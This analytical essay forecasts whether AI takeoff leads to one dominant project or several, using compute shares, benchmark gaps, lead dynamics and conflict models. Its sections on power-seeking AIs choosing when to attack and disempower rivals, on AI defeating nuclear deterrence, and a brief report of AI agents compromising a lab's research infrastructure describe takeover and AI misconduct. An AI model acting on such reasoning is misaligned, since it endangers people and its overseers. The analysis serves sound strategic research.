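The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in test scores. The Council on Foreign Relations figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China date from May 2025. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives newer estimates from Epoch's researchers that the United States acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power from 2022 onwards, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 10 percent by performance but about 18 percent by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls. The 2025 figures describe installed clusters and the newer ones mostly describe purchases, so they don't form a trend, but the rise from 72 to 78 percent suggests the American share is growing.

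China also has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres, according to July 2026 data in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). That list includes sites still under construction and accounts for about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it would understate the computing power of a country that spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

China has perhaps a seventh of America's computing power, yet its models are only a few months behind. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that the top closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their makers have for training and research. Part of his explanation is that the makers of open models are very good at keeping pace on well-established benchmarks, while closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open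 ones with similar scores. If so, benchmark scores make China look closer than it is.

National shares don't measure how many poles there are inside the United States. The 78 percent is split among rivals if US companies stay independent, but a joint national project could control most of it.

### Why public rankings can mislead

Old tests make models look closer than they are, because scores bunch together near the top. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests from the period of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scaled so that the best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, while its open rival Llama-2-70B averaged 39.9. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 on the same tests and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 95.5. The tests had little room left to show a gap by then, so these close scores don't establish that it had closed for good.

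Index makers respond by replacing tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to questions that companies cannot see in advance. Version 5 made larger changes. Kimi went from three points behind the leader on the previous version to 12 behind. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Argon, which had tied at 53 in September, were seven points apart in October, although neither model had changed.

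The measured gap also depends on whether companies can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not.

Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in price. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. A project with the cheaper model could run about eight times as many copies on the same budget, and if those copies were doing AI research, the two projects would be far from equal. This comparison uses list prices, and what a company pays to run its own model may be quite different. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place at $26.54 per task, while Google's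 Neon cost $6.44 per task.

The largest gap in the evidence is that rankings mostly cover models that companies have released. Raschka warns that the leading companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models. If two companies' public models are equally capable, but one company keeps each model private for six months and the other releases each model as soon as it is ready, the first company is six months ahead. A company that expects an intelligence explosion might have good reasons to hold back its best models, including using them for its own research first.

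A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December is rare public evidence of what the two companies hold in private. In recent months, researchers at each company who were testing unreleased models independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

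This is decent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are close. The tasks that matter most in a race are ones that no released model can do, and both companies managed a very difficult one within months of each other. But they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so one may have been well ahead of the other. We also can't tell from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses, how much of the work their researchers did, or what Google or the Chinese companies have in private.

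### From 2026 to the crucial period

If the point of no return were a few weeks away, these figures would be nearly enough to show that the crucial period would be multipolar among companies. At least three companies are close on every public measure, and the one piece of evidence about private models suggests that two of them are close there as well. Only a large hidden lead would make the period unipolar. The answer is less clear among states, because an American lead of a few months combined with seven times the computing power might or might not be enough to coerce China, and no benchmark measures this.

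This evidence quickly becomes less useful the later the crucial period comes. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. If the American share of new capacity fell from 75 to 50 percent, the American share of the total would drop to about 58 percent within a year. If the crucial period ended in December 2028, about nine-tenths of the computing power in use by then would be capacity that does not exist yet.

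The close race of 2026 also took place under conditions that may not last. Rivals could hire each other's researchers, study each other's products and buy the same chips, and people still directed the research. A company whose AI did most of its research might pull ahead, or many more groups might match the leaders if model weights were stolen or published. Google's return suggests that a lead can disappear within months, but Google already had the money, chips and staff to catch up.

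Public rankings would probably also show a transition late, because it could happen inside a company before any outsider had tested the model responsible. Forecasters would learn more from the date each company's internal models first managed a given task, such as running a research project unaided. The companies have kept those dates from the public for the discoveries in cryptography, though the US government may well know the dates.

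## Does a lead grow or shrink as AI progress speeds up?

When AI progress speeds up, the leader's advantage can shrink in time while growing in capability. In 2019, Kokotajlo confused two ways of measuring a lead, and the correction he later published explains much of what determines whether a close race stays close.

### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Christiano compared takeoff to an Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. People who cited this comparison often concluded that no project could pull far ahead, because ideas would spread among many projects through trade and theft. Kokotajlo accepted the speed-up but still gave a 30 percent or higher chance that a single project or AI would be able to dominate the world.

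The argument starts from how quickly military technology used to go out of date. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. Kokotajlo borrows the rating system from chess, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. On this view, there were several times in the last 300 years when the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. The comparison relies on hypothetical wars, because no country has ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others.

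Kokotajlo argues that a project doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to pull ahead. It only needs more secret ideas than any single rival. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of twenty rivals has 30. The rivals have 600 secret ideas between them, but each can use only 1,030 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the gap will grow.

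The leader also has to keep its secrets long enough. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology, since they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. An AI company can also live on investors' money for years, so it does not have to sell its best ideas.

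In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and one of them is a year ahead. Its lead falls to six months midway through takeoff, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

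### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a bigger mistake that the critics in the comments had missed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that the essay had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times faster, a rival needs only about four months to match a stock of secret ideas that would previously have taken three years. To stay three years ahead, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas.

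The review illustrates this with a simple model. Each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. It can keep a discovery secret or share it with everyone, and other projects may rediscover what it keeps secret. If all projects keep everything secret, the leader's extra ideas help it find more, so its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when it reaches the highway.

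If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90 percent are public, it's as if a strong wind provided 90 percent of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The front car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite of the original conclusion. The more widely projects share progress, the harder it is for any of them to get a decisive advantage. If the leader produces only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

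A reader asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted the model was "a bit janky". The reader seems right, at least if we keep the assumption that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination. Suppose a tenfold speed-up cuts both the leader's actual lead in time and the lead it needs to a tenth. The leader is then as close to domination as before, and gets closer only by accumulating more secret ideas. The 2019 essay shortened the lead needed but left the actual lead unchanged.

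### Two worked examples

Suppose again that the leader of the three projects is six months ahead. The capability of its AI (say, the amount of research it can do in a day) doubles every six months, and its rivals follow the same path six months later. The leader's AI is then twice as capable as its rivals', because the ratio is 2^(lead in time ÷ doubling time), or 2^(6/6). If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays at six months, the leader's AI is 2^6, or 64, times as capable as its rivals'.

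The gap takes six months to open fully. Two months after the leader speeds up, its lead is four months of progress at the old pace plus two months at the new pace. That is about 2.7 doublings, or a factor of about 6. The factor reaches 64 when the rivals get to the point where the leader sped up. If the leader's progress then slows back to one doubling every six months, the factor returns to 2 within another six months.

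This matters most if takeoff starts gradually and then suddenly speeds up, as in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*. The race could look close for years before a 64-fold gap opened in six months, even if the leader stayed the same amount of time ahead. Issawiki suggests that Christiano would still not expect one project to dominate, because the runners-up would soon reach the leader's current capability and could fight back fairly well in the meantime. In the example, the runners-up still take six months to reach that level, and the leader advances 64-fold in that time.

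The second example allows for shared ideas. The lead in time is roughly the leader's stock of secret ideas divided by the rate at which a rival discovers ideas. With 60 secret ideas and a rival that discovers 10 a month, the leader is six months ahead. Suppose discovery becomes ten times faster, so the rival discovers 100 ideas a month, but the leader's stock only doubles to 120 because most of the new ideas are public. The lead shrinks to 1.2 months. The leader would have needed 600 secret ideas to stay six months ahead.

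The table combines the two examples. Every doubling takes the same number of ideas, and progress becomes six times faster, so the doubling time falls from six months to one month.

| Case | Lead in time | Doubling time | Leader's AI compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| Secret ideas increase sixfold | 6 months | 1 month | 64 times |
| Secret ideas double | 2 months | 1 month | 4 times |
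| Secret ideas stay the same | 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

When the leader's secret ideas double, its lead in time falls by two-thirds, but its lead in capability grows from twofold to fourfold. A forecaster who looked only at the lead in time would think the race had become closer. The lead in capability shrinks only if the lead in time falls by a larger proportion than capability's doubling time does.

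### What decides how much of a lead survives

The share of progress that the leader makes itself is probably the most important factor. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. Nobody publishes such shares, but computing power gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half. If research is spread in the same way, no company reaches 30 percent, but a project that combined all the American companies easily would. This fits the view Kokotajlo attributes to Christiano, that a major world power might pull far ahead but a company would not.

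The size of a leader's advantage depends partly on how well it keeps its research secret. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least one leading company therefore believes that its secrets could save a rival months of work. Such secrets may be stolen, but if research speeds up and theft does not, the leader will have more secrets that have not yet been stolen at any given time. Kokotajlo accepted this point from a commenter but was not sure that it outweighs the effect of faster discovery.

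Being ahead also brings advantages that have little to do with ideas. A project widely known to be leading attracts researchers and investors more easily. It may get better data because it has more users, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But a company that keeps its best AI to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, and a rival with fewer scruples about selling its own AI could use the proceeds to overtake it.

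#### Computing power

Thieves can reduce a lead in ideas by copying them, but not a lead in computing power, because two projects can't use the same chip at the same time. The effect of a lead in computing power depends on how research combines computing power and labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. In this model, if AI increases research labour tenfold and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 3.5 times faster. A project with half the leader's research labour can keep up if it has 2.3 times the leader's computing power.

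By the same formula, America's sevenfold advantage in computing power should make its software progress about 2.4 times as fast as China's, if the two countries have equal research labour and use the same share of their chips for research. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. One explanation is that Chinese companies get much of their progress from public or copied ideas, the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison.

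#### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts limit the overall speed, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where AI writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

If AI did a share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would become 1 ÷ (1 − share) times faster. A company that had automated 30 percent of the work would move 1.4 times as fast as before, only slightly faster than a rival at 20 percent, which would move 1.25 times as fast. At 99 and 95 percent, they would move 100 and 20 times as fast. The bottleneck of human work therefore keeps companies close for a long time and then lets the leader pull ahead quite suddenly, unless a shortage of chips slows it down first.

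If ideas become harder to find, the leader will meet the hard ones first. Its doubling time will get longer, and a six-month lead will give it a smaller and smaller advantage. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's review thought that each capability would separately improve rapidly at first and then level off. Projects that had worked on different capabilities would be ahead in different ones, and a project that was behind overall could still have an overwhelming advantage in an important one, such as breaking into computers.

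#### Pauses

A leader may also pause, and a pause of a given length loses more ground when progress is faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Suppose a company instead halted all AI development for two weeks while an equally capable rival kept going. The rival's AI would end up about 6 percent more capable if capability was doubling every six months, and about 40 percent more capable if it was doubling every month.

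Companies could avoid this penalty by stopping at the same level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, which each company would cross only after getting better at understanding and monitoring its AI. If companies respected such limits, the leader would reach each one first and have to wait while the others caught up. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing data on the company's progress that Kaplan notes companies rarely share. The data cover pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Pretraining loss doesn't include the gains from those later stages, so a company could stay within a limit on it and still pull ahead.

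### When AI does most of the research

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, treats the first worked example as a serious possibility. Cotra argues that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, today's gap of a few months between the top companies will mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now. A company that is a few months ahead when AI matches people at AI research has a good chance of quickly developing AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems. Cotra adds that this depends heavily on how fast takeoff is.

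The argument requires the lead in time to survive the speed-up. Kokotajlo's review gives a reason to doubt this, but automation may weaken that reason. A company that gets 90 percent of its new ideas from outside today might get most of them from its own AI researchers a few years from now, and those results would never have to leave its computers. If so, leads will tend to shrink early in takeoff, while progress still comes mostly from shared ideas, and hold up much better later, when each month matters more.

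One of Cotra's remedies is to require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's AIs as researchers, but they would have to pay the leader's prices and would still lack its other secrets and perhaps its chips. The gap would therefore shrink but probably not close.

Some people who model a race between superpowers make the stronger claim that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements.

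That reason isn't enough to show that the lead in time will grow. The front car on the ramp is always the faster of the two, but its lead in seconds stays the same. To gain time, the leader has to get through each stage faster than its rival later does. It might do this by having more chips or by sabotaging the rival. Otherwise, only its lead in capability can grow, and even that stops growing if both projects settle into the same steady doubling time. The capability lead shrinks if the leader's secrets leak or its progress slows.

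### From a head start to economic dominance

A lead in AI could also grow through the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance within any strategically important period. The advantage is in income and does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and stays under control.

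The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Three kinds of feedback can widen these gaps. Better AI may speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Wider use may provide experience that improves the AI, which leads to wider use. And extra income may pay for more hardware. Imitation by the follower, among other things, narrows the gaps.

When hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, the lead grows if the strength of learning from use, multiplied by the strength with which better AI increases use, exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would fade by themselves. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the strengths multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the fade rates to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows even though imitation is fast. In another, the strengths multiply to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the fade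 rates to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 20 percent of the simulations, the follower's economy was on course to catch up. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common but had almost no effect on whether the follower was on course to catch up. In the remaining simulations, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

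These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not probabilities. The strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI research ranged evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, had one by construction. About 78 percent of these (1,942) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the 1,500 or so runs without an intelligence explosion. In this model, then, whether the gap grows that large depends mostly on whether that feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

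The model cannot show whether it will. To set the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma assumed, for simplicity, that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would remain as an advantage after the follower had imitated what it could. How much would actually remain is Kokotajlo's question about hoarded and shared ideas, and nobody has measured it.

Sytsma also simulated what happens if the follower responds only once the leader is five times richer. A strong campaign to deny the leader chips and slow its research prevented a 100-fold income gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. An intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to produce a gap that large, so a forecaster who waited for a large income gap might miss the whole crucial period.

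### How far the feedback had gone by late 2026

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that the AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based its estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude models both investigated how the work was done and graded how automated it was.

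OpenAI uses different measures, so we can't tell from the figures which company is ahead. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent activity for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

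EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents are much better at some parts of research than others, succeeding at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the work of writing code that serves models to users. By Amdahl's law, the parts they do badly will increasingly limit the overall speed of research.

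These figures don't measure how much faster research has become. METR tried to estimate that for Anthropic, and attributed about 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50 percent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from the chips. If Tadepalli is right, a company with the best AI researchers won't get far ahead unless it can also keep adding chips.

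So far the feedback is probably too weak to separate the leading companies. If two companies were both on Anthropic's path but six months apart, AI would have led 26 percent of the first company's research in August and almost none of the second's. Even if AI had done that 26 percent instantly, under Amdahl's law the first company would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But the share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and each further increase of that size would raise the speed by more than the last.

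## When could a leader overpower its rivals, and would they strike first?

A project with a huge lead in capability can dominate its rivals only if it can attack before they have working defences. Rivals who expect such a lead may act before it develops. Philosophers have modelled the leader's attack, and political scientists have long studied why countries that expect to fall behind go to war.

### The lag-attack-defence model

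In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two power-seeking AIs, one of which begins its takeoff first. They use "takeoff" to mean the period from when an AI comes into existence to when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet defended itself. The first AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, because a rival might later interfere with its plans. The second AI expects this and prepares a defence as soon as it can.

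The leader's attack is ready after its takeoff plus the time it needs to prepare. The rival's defence is ready after the lag, the rival's own takeoff and the time it needs to prepare. If both takeoffs last equally long, they cancel out, and the outcome is unipolar when

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rival is six months behind and needs one month to prepare a defence. The leader wins if it can prepare its attack in less than seven months. The attacker has the advantage in this model, because a rival that prepares its defence as fast as the leader prepares its attack still loses if it starts later.

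Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. One is to treat each time as normally distributed. In their example, the lag averages 15 (days, say), the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Lag plus defence time minus attack time then averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this difference is above zero, which is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

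The result depends heavily on how long the attack takes. If the attack took 15 days on average and nothing else changed, the difference would average +3, and the leader would win about three-quarters of the time.

The other method only requires ranking the three times by length. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible rankings. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days and the defence to take about half as long as the attack.

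| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the lag plus the defence time may also exceed the attack time in the last two rows.

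The figures of 0.003 and 0.92 are both illustrations. They differ so much because one assumes that an attack takes twice as long as the lag, and the other that it takes a small fraction of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards short attack times, mainly because of cybersecurity research. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. But the advantage may pass to the defender once it can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so AI that is very good at finding them could help either side.

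The model also resembles hacking more than conventional war. In the model, a successful attack defeats the rival completely and a completed defence stops every later attack, which is true of few wars.

### Would the leader choose to attack?

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI weigh its possible gains and losses. If V is the value of winning, N the value of not attacking and F the value of a failed attack, the leader should attack when its chance of success is greater than (N − F) ÷ (V − F).

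For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 50. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader needs a better than even chance of winning. If failure brings retaliation and is worth −900, the leader needs a chance of more than 95 percent. If failure leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, it is also worth 50, and any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a power-seeking AI to value victory far more than peace, and conclude that it would almost always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

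That conclusion depends on what the AI wants and what it needs. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala points out that an AI that cares about living people would avoid the most destructive methods, and might need much more sophisticated abilities to take over without them. An AI that runs on electricity from human-run power stations needs to keep them running until it can replace them, but it may attack anyway if it thinks people are about to destroy it. Sotala argues that a small advantage in one offensive skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough, so a project could become dangerous without being far ahead in general.

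The follower could attack too, but it would have to make up for its late start. Its attack succeeds only if attack time plus lag is less than the leader's defence time.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead therefore has good reason to defend itself. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, and either AI needs three months to prepare an attack or one month to prepare a defence. Counting from when the leader starts, its attack would be ready in month three and would succeed, because the follower couldn't have a defence until month seven. The follower's attack wouldn't be ready until month nine and would fail if the leader had 
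spent month one preparing a defence. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower therefore has at most a 50 percent chance of a successful attack, and it has no defence while it prepares one. AI companies in 2026 face similar uncertainty, because they can't see each other's unreleased models.

This suggests that secrecy could prevent attacks, whereas political scientists often blame wars on uncertainty about who is stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that information prevents wars by helping rivals reach a bargain, but their model leaves bargaining out. They think AIs would find it hard to trust each other's promises, and that a follower that made concessions would only give the leader more to attack with.

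Having several rivals also discourages attack, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among them. If it had a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 59 percent. But the results might not be independent, because if all five ran similar software, one newly discovered flaw could be enough to defeat them all.

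### When takeoff lasts longer for some

The length of takeoff drops out of the model only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for everyone. They acknowledge that it may not be, and that the model is easy to adjust. The leader then wins when

attack time < lag + defence time + (rival's takeoff − leader's takeoff).

Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and its takeoff lasts twelve months. If the rival copies some of the leader's discoveries and finishes its own takeoff in eight months, only two months of the lead remain. Similarly, if the leader spends an extra five months making sure that its AI is safe, and its rival doesn't, its six-month lead shrinks to one month.

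If the leader and its rival take off at different speeds, the length of the takeoff can matter a great deal. Suppose the rival has fewer chips and always takes 20 percent longer than the leader. That adds 2.4 months to the lead in a one-year takeoff and two years in a ten-year takeoff. A slow takeoff would then help the leader, contrary to the usual view, unless the rival could use the extra time to copy the leader's ideas or buy more chips.

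Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also disagree with Bostrom about whether a speed-up partway through takeoff matters. Bostrom imagines a leader with a six-month head start in a takeoff that lasts a year. AI takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point" and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point, which Bostrom thinks would be decisive. The speed-up makes no difference in the lag-attack-defence model, because the lag is still six months and the attack and defence times are fixed.

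Bostrom's argument seems better here. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the outcome depends only on who is ready first, and they concede that their conclusion fails if relative capability affects the chance of winning. In one simple formula from the economics of conflict, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. A leader with twice its rival's capability would then win 67 percent of the time, and one with 64 times its rival's capability would win 98 percent of the time. So attacking with a six-month lead could be risky before research speeds up but almost certain to succeed afterwards.

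### Nuclear weapons

The model treats a rival as helpless until its AI has prepared a defence, but even a country with far better AI can't safely conquer a rival that can respond to an attack with a devastating nuclear strike (a "second-strike capability"). In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, discussed how AI might remove this protection. AI could help a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which the rival's leaders would order a launch, or build missile defences that make retaliation hopeless.

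Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker.

AI would probably help more with finding missile launchers that move by road, because intelligence agencies already collect more images and signals than their analysts can process. But the defender can build decoys, cover roads with netting or drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Hacking the defender's command networks may be the most plausible approach.

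An attack on a rival's nuclear arsenal would have to destroy all of it. If the rival has 400 warheads and the attacker destroys 95 percent, 20 are left. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a president would have to risk their own country's cities on an AI's assurance that it had found every warhead. Fearon similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a massive economic and military advantage from AI would not make it safe to invade a well-prepared nuclear power.

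Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could open dangerous periods when AI improves faster than other countries can adapt their defences. The risk is greatest when the improvement is hard to see. Rivals would notice a country filling the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice its AI getting much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Military organisations would still need time to test and adopt a new capability. This argument is strong against methods people can foresee, but much weaker against ones that only a superintelligence would think of, a possibility that Winter-Levy also raises.

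Nuclear deterrence also protects only some of the actors that forecasters count. It wouldn't stop one American company from overpowering another, or a nuclear power from coercing a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. An AI acting for itself may also be harder to deter because it has no cities to lose, though it may need chip factories and power stations. The world could therefore become unipolar among companies while several states remained too dangerous to coerce.

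### A company and its government

A company that wanted to dominate the world would first have to get past its own government, which can arrest its executives and seize its data centres. In the model's terms, the government is another defender that could act within days if it noticed the danger. The company might do better to work with officials or gain influence over them than to fight them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that many independent companies make key decisions about American AI. It predicts that the government will take a more active role if China starts attacking American projects.

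Other countries may treat a company's lead as its government's lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the American government can buy capabilities from independent companies, as it already does with most weapons, and may become more closely involved with AI companies in future. Rivals may also think these links are closer than they are. Chinese military researchers regularly treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built a superhuman system for the board game Go called AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A foreign government might therefore react to an American company's lead long before that company could threaten anyone.

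### Why a rival might strike first

War is destructive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 percent chance of defeating Weakville. Both would be better off dividing what they are disputing roughly in proportion to their strength than fighting over it.

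*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, especially when one side is about to become much stronger. The rising country can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will be tempted to demand more. Its rival knows this, and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

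This can happen even if both governments want to avoid a war and understand each other perfectly. The declining country may attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack by its rival.

Powell (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple version, war destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, and the rising country's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the future matters enough to both countries, the declining country does better by fighting now when

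Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), and two countries each have an even chance of winning today. After one country's AI takeoff, its chance will be 90 percent (Δ = 0.4). If its rival fights now, the rival can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the rival waits, the rising country will be able to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves the rival at most 0.28, so the rival does better by fighting now. But if the rising country's chance would increase only to 60 percent, the rival could get up to 0.52 by waiting. In this example, the rival does better by fighting now if the shift is larger than 0.25.

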